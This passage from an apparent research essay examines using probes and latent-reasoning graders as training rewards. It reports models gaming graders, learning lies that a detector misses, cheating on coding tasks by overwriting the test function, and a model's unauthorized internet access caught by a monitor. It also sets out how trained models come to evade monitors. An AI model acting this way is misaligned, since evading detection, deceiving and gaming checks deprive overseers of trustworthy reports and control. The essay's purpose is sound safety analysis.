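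The third snapshot after training priced each plank at $300, as if it were a table, and calculated a profit of $222,000. Ren suggests two reasons why such errors survive. The grader scores a whole paragraph at once, so a brief error may barely affect the average. It also sometimes scores arithmetic with mismatched units too highly, "allowing the policy to “game” the reward early in the trajectory". Ren separately warns that the model might learn phrases or formatting that the grader scores highly without reasoning any better.

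A person can at least see this kind of fault in snapshots, but not in a probe's score. Still, fluent snapshots are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the quality grade rewards clarity directly. A model could learn to write clearly about planks after every pass and still make the same mistakes.

The rise in accuracy and the smaller gains on MATH and MathQA suggest that some reasoning did improve. But the plank example shows that the decoded text and the final answer are only loosely connected. The third snapshot is readable and wrong, yet the final answer is right, so the later passes either corrected the mistake or never used it. Huginn's later states do depend on its earlier ones, but not necessarily on the content of the decoded text.

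Several tests could distinguish better reasoning from better-looking snapshots. People, or a grader not used in training, could grade snapshots from before and after training. If the training grader's grades rose much more than theirs, the model would be exploiting that grader. Other training runs could reward only clarity, or only whether each snapshot contains the right answer. If either produced the same 3-point gain, grading the reasoning would have added little. Training with the process grades shuffled between attempts would show whether their content mattered.

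None of those tests would show whether the graded states still drive the answer. A researcher could check this by running the paired-problem test on those states before and after training. LSRL includes no such intervention.

Further training on thoughts whose decoded answers were right slightly raised the accuracy and readability of FLaRe, the model with its own text decoder, but its answers followed swapped-in thoughts less often. This could mean that the model had started doing some of its reasoning outside the thoughts, but it may instead have become better at using the question to correct a thought that didn't match it. Either way, a supervisor who tracked only accuracy and readability would have missed the weaker connection between thoughts and answers, which is a reason to run the swap test as well.

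### Lie detectors in the training of text models

Larger experiments have used probes to set training rewards, but in models that write text. For latent reasoning they are evidence by analogy.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, asked whether a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to avoid detection. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that contradicts the background. They trained the detector, a linear probe on a vector from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5% of the examples.

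The detector then helped to label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1, a detected lie scored −1, and an undetected lie scored 2. These scores imitate a reviewer who prefers pleasant lies unless the detector flags them. The reviewer chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, so the training rewarded undetected deception.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels in two ways. With GRPO, the model writes new replies during training and learns from a reward model's scores. With DPO, it learns from a fixed set of paired replies instead of writing its own. The table shows results for three of the trained models on 100 prompts.

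| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained models' lying rate jumped to more than 85% of replies once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, the rate stayed under 25% at realistic levels of detection.

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, and a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

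The incentives alone don't explain these results. If a model lied indiscriminately and the detector caught a share $t$ of its lies, each lie would be worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

compared with 1 for the truth. Lying would pay only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. Yet a detector that caught 57% still produced a model that lied almost all the time. The model must have come to favour lies that the detector missed, so the catch rate measured before training no longer described how well the detector worked.

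The deceptive model only partly evaded the detector. Many of its replies scored well above truthful ones while staying below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A supervisor who kept the original threshold would have seen very few alarms and might have concluded that the model was honest.

The safest conditions in these experiments were a detector that caught more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, and a strong KL penalty towards an honest model. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. They are unsure whether the results would hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers also now train reasoning models with weaker KL penalties.

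### Probes that rewarded better corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. Their team at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. One pair of probes found claims that were likely to be false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each one, and a second pair rewarded good retractions and corrections. The team had trained these reward probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web.

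The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model's own first drafts. Another 13 came from the claims that the corrections resolved, and 35 came from placing retractions and corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Most of the benefit therefore requires the probes to keep running after training. With its corrections kept out of the running text, the trained model achieved a 31% reduction, about the same as the original model achieved with the probes and corrections.

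Rewarding the model with a probe cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. This saving is the practical appeal of the method, especially where no answer key exists.

Prasad and colleagues took precautions to keep the model from evading the reward probes. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden vectors. They also multiplied the probe score by a judge's ratings for legibility and relevance. After training, the model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't evading the probes by making fewer claims.

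They then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own vectors and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rate hardly changed, which is reassuring about drift because it suggests that training hadn't scrambled the representations the probes read. It is weaker evidence about evasion, since the trained model had nothing to gain from changing those vectors. The final evaluation also relied on the same Gemini set-up that had produced the probes' labels, so it might miss errors the probes had inherited, although the researchers audited some results by hand. They acknowledge that more training could still lead the model to evade the probes.

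Experiments designed to defeat monitors have also had mixed results, with some monitors failing once models trained against them and others holding up.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Both groups ran the trained model's text through an unchanged model. Cundy and Gleave also applied their detector to the original model's vectors, not to those of the model in training. The trained models could therefore influence the reader only by writing different text, and people or a language model could check that text.

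A latent reasoning model has no equivalent. If a frozen copy of Coconut works through the question itself, we learn nothing about the trained model's thoughts. The frozen copy could instead take those thoughts as input, but they are vectors, and training can shift them in any direction, including directions that change the copy's response for no good reason. A legibility rating can't rule this out, because no one knows what a legible vector would be. LSRL is closer to the text experiments in this respect, since its output layers stay fixed and its grader reads words.

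Text can also make the probe unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment on a verifiable task in which probes detected cheating almost perfectly but were barely more useful than reading the output, where the cheating was obvious. If a text model learns to evade a probe, its output may still reveal the cheating, whereas a latent model's faulty step may not affect the output until it causes a wrong answer.

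For these reasons, I expect the conditions for success to be harder to meet with latent reasoning. The best detectors in the text experiments caught over 90% of lies. But the process reward model that Wang and colleagues built for Coconut was less accurate overall than labeling every step bad, so it would be a very weak basis for a reward.

### The case for training on a reader

When a reader detects a problem, a supervisor who can't train the model can only discard the answer or stop the model. The model will then make the same mistake next time. Training it on the reader's verdict might remove the cause of the mistake.

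Latent thoughts can also become uninformative when training doesn't target their content. Under standard training, Coconut's answers on ProsQA largely stopped changing to match edits to the puzzle. Jin and colleagues partly prevented this by training each thought to predict the concept reached by the step it replaced. Their method uses a known correct target, which is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it shows that training on the readable content of thoughts can strengthen their link to the question.

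The argument is strongest where answers are hard to check. A developer can reward right answers on school arithmetic without a reader, but for a long research task or an open question, the reader's verdict may be the only reward that is practical to use thousands of times.

*Steering RL training* studies a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks by overwriting the function that tested its code. It compares two intermediate choices, penalizing flagged attempts and screening them out of the update. With screening, the model never receives a negative reward, but any cheating the monitor misses still earns a reward, so the model can drift towards undetected cheating. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, understanding of how to use monitors in training is generally limited.

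### The case for keeping a reader out of training

*Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* argues that a model's written reasoning may contain information that training has taught it to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The paper compares written reasoning with the model's internal vectors in this respect. The information is useful because nobody has rewarded the model for keeping it out of its reasoning. This advantage may disappear once the reasoning affects the reward.

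OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's written step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. LSRL does the opposite for latent reasoning, since its grader reads the decoded steps and its grades enter the reward. Latent Thought Credit is closer to the guideline.

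Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. It published an analysis of the effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, including its assessment of the evidence that the exposure didn't damage monitorability. Both organizations could investigate this because the reasoning was still in words. A similar accident with a reader of latent reasoning would be much harder to investigate, since the affected reader might be the main source of evidence.

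OpenAI also uses readers of hidden vectors during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's activity at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computation for the activity they monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September it flagged a model's unauthorized access to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. It is unclear from either article whether an alarm also lowers the model's reward. If it doesn't, this is a large-scale example of reserving a reader for checking.

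The reader can stop working even if its verdict is kept out of the reward, because training on final answers can also shift the vectors it reads. Developers therefore need to keep testing it during training. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that, during training and before deployment, it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, which it calls monitorability.

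### How a held-out reader can lose its independence

A supervisor could train on one reader and keep another for checking. This works only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both are linear probes whose weights have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$. Moving a thought a distance $\delta$ along the first probe's weights changes the two totals by

$$\Delta_{\text{trained}} = \delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{held-out}} = c\,\delta$$

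If the probes learned from the same examples and $c$ is 0.9, the held-out probe's total rises 90% as much as the total of the probe used as the reward, even if the reasoning hasn't changed. A score that rises only on the reward probe is a warning sign, but a rise on both could come from better reasoning or from a mistake the probes share.

More independent checks would use different labels or a different kind of reader. An intervention is better still, because a model has to use the thought to pass the paired-problem test, regardless of a probe's output.

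Developers can also optimize against a held-out reader without adding it to the reward, for example by running the training ten times and releasing the model with the fewest alarms. Choosing one run in ten amounts to only 1.4 nats on the KL scale used for best-of-N, far weaker than thousands of training updates on the alarm itself. But the effect accumulates if developers keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop. One remedy is to reserve a final reader for the finished model, though it can't serve as a clean test again once its results have changed the training.

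### Retraining the reader

If training makes a reader unreliable, a developer can collect new trajectories from the changed model, label them and train the reader again. Ren proposes something like this for LSRL, with new labels every few rounds of training. Retraining would probably correct some of the grader's leniency towards errors such as pricing planks as if they were tables.

New labels for a latent reward model can take a lot of compute. Relabelling LSRL's 500 training problems once would take about 3.1 million completions at the rate You and colleagues used for LatentRM, which was 6,144 per problem. Those labels would still measure how promising the reasoning is, not whether it is valid. A probe for misaligned reasoning would need fresh examples with true labels from a source other than the probe, which are difficult to get outside a model with known triggers.

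Retraining the reader on the changed model can also create blind spots like those that Bersia and Gaintseva found in activation oracles. If training has introduced the same fault into every latent thought, the new reader might learn to ignore it.

Even with good labels, putting a retrained reader back into the reward gives the model a new target. Each round might remove only the errors that the current reader can find. Rising scores wouldn't show whether the faulty reasoning had gone or had only become harder to detect.

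A retrained reader is more informative if it isn't used in the reward. Suppose the old probe no longer detects faulty subtraction, but a new probe, trained on independently labelled thoughts from the finished model, can still distinguish faulty trajectories from sound ones. The model has then learned to score well on the old probe without correcting the fault. If the new probe can't distinguish them either, the result is less clear, because the information may be absent or may now be encoded in a way that a simple probe can't detect.

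For small arithmetic models, I think developers should try training on a reader's verdict, since the answers are easy to check and a failed experiment does no harm. For a deployed model whose reasoning nobody can otherwise inspect, a gain like LSRL's 3 points on GSM8K wouldn't justify training on the only reader available. If the task offers no other reward, the developer should first have at least one independent reader and a way to test the latent thoughts by intervening on them.
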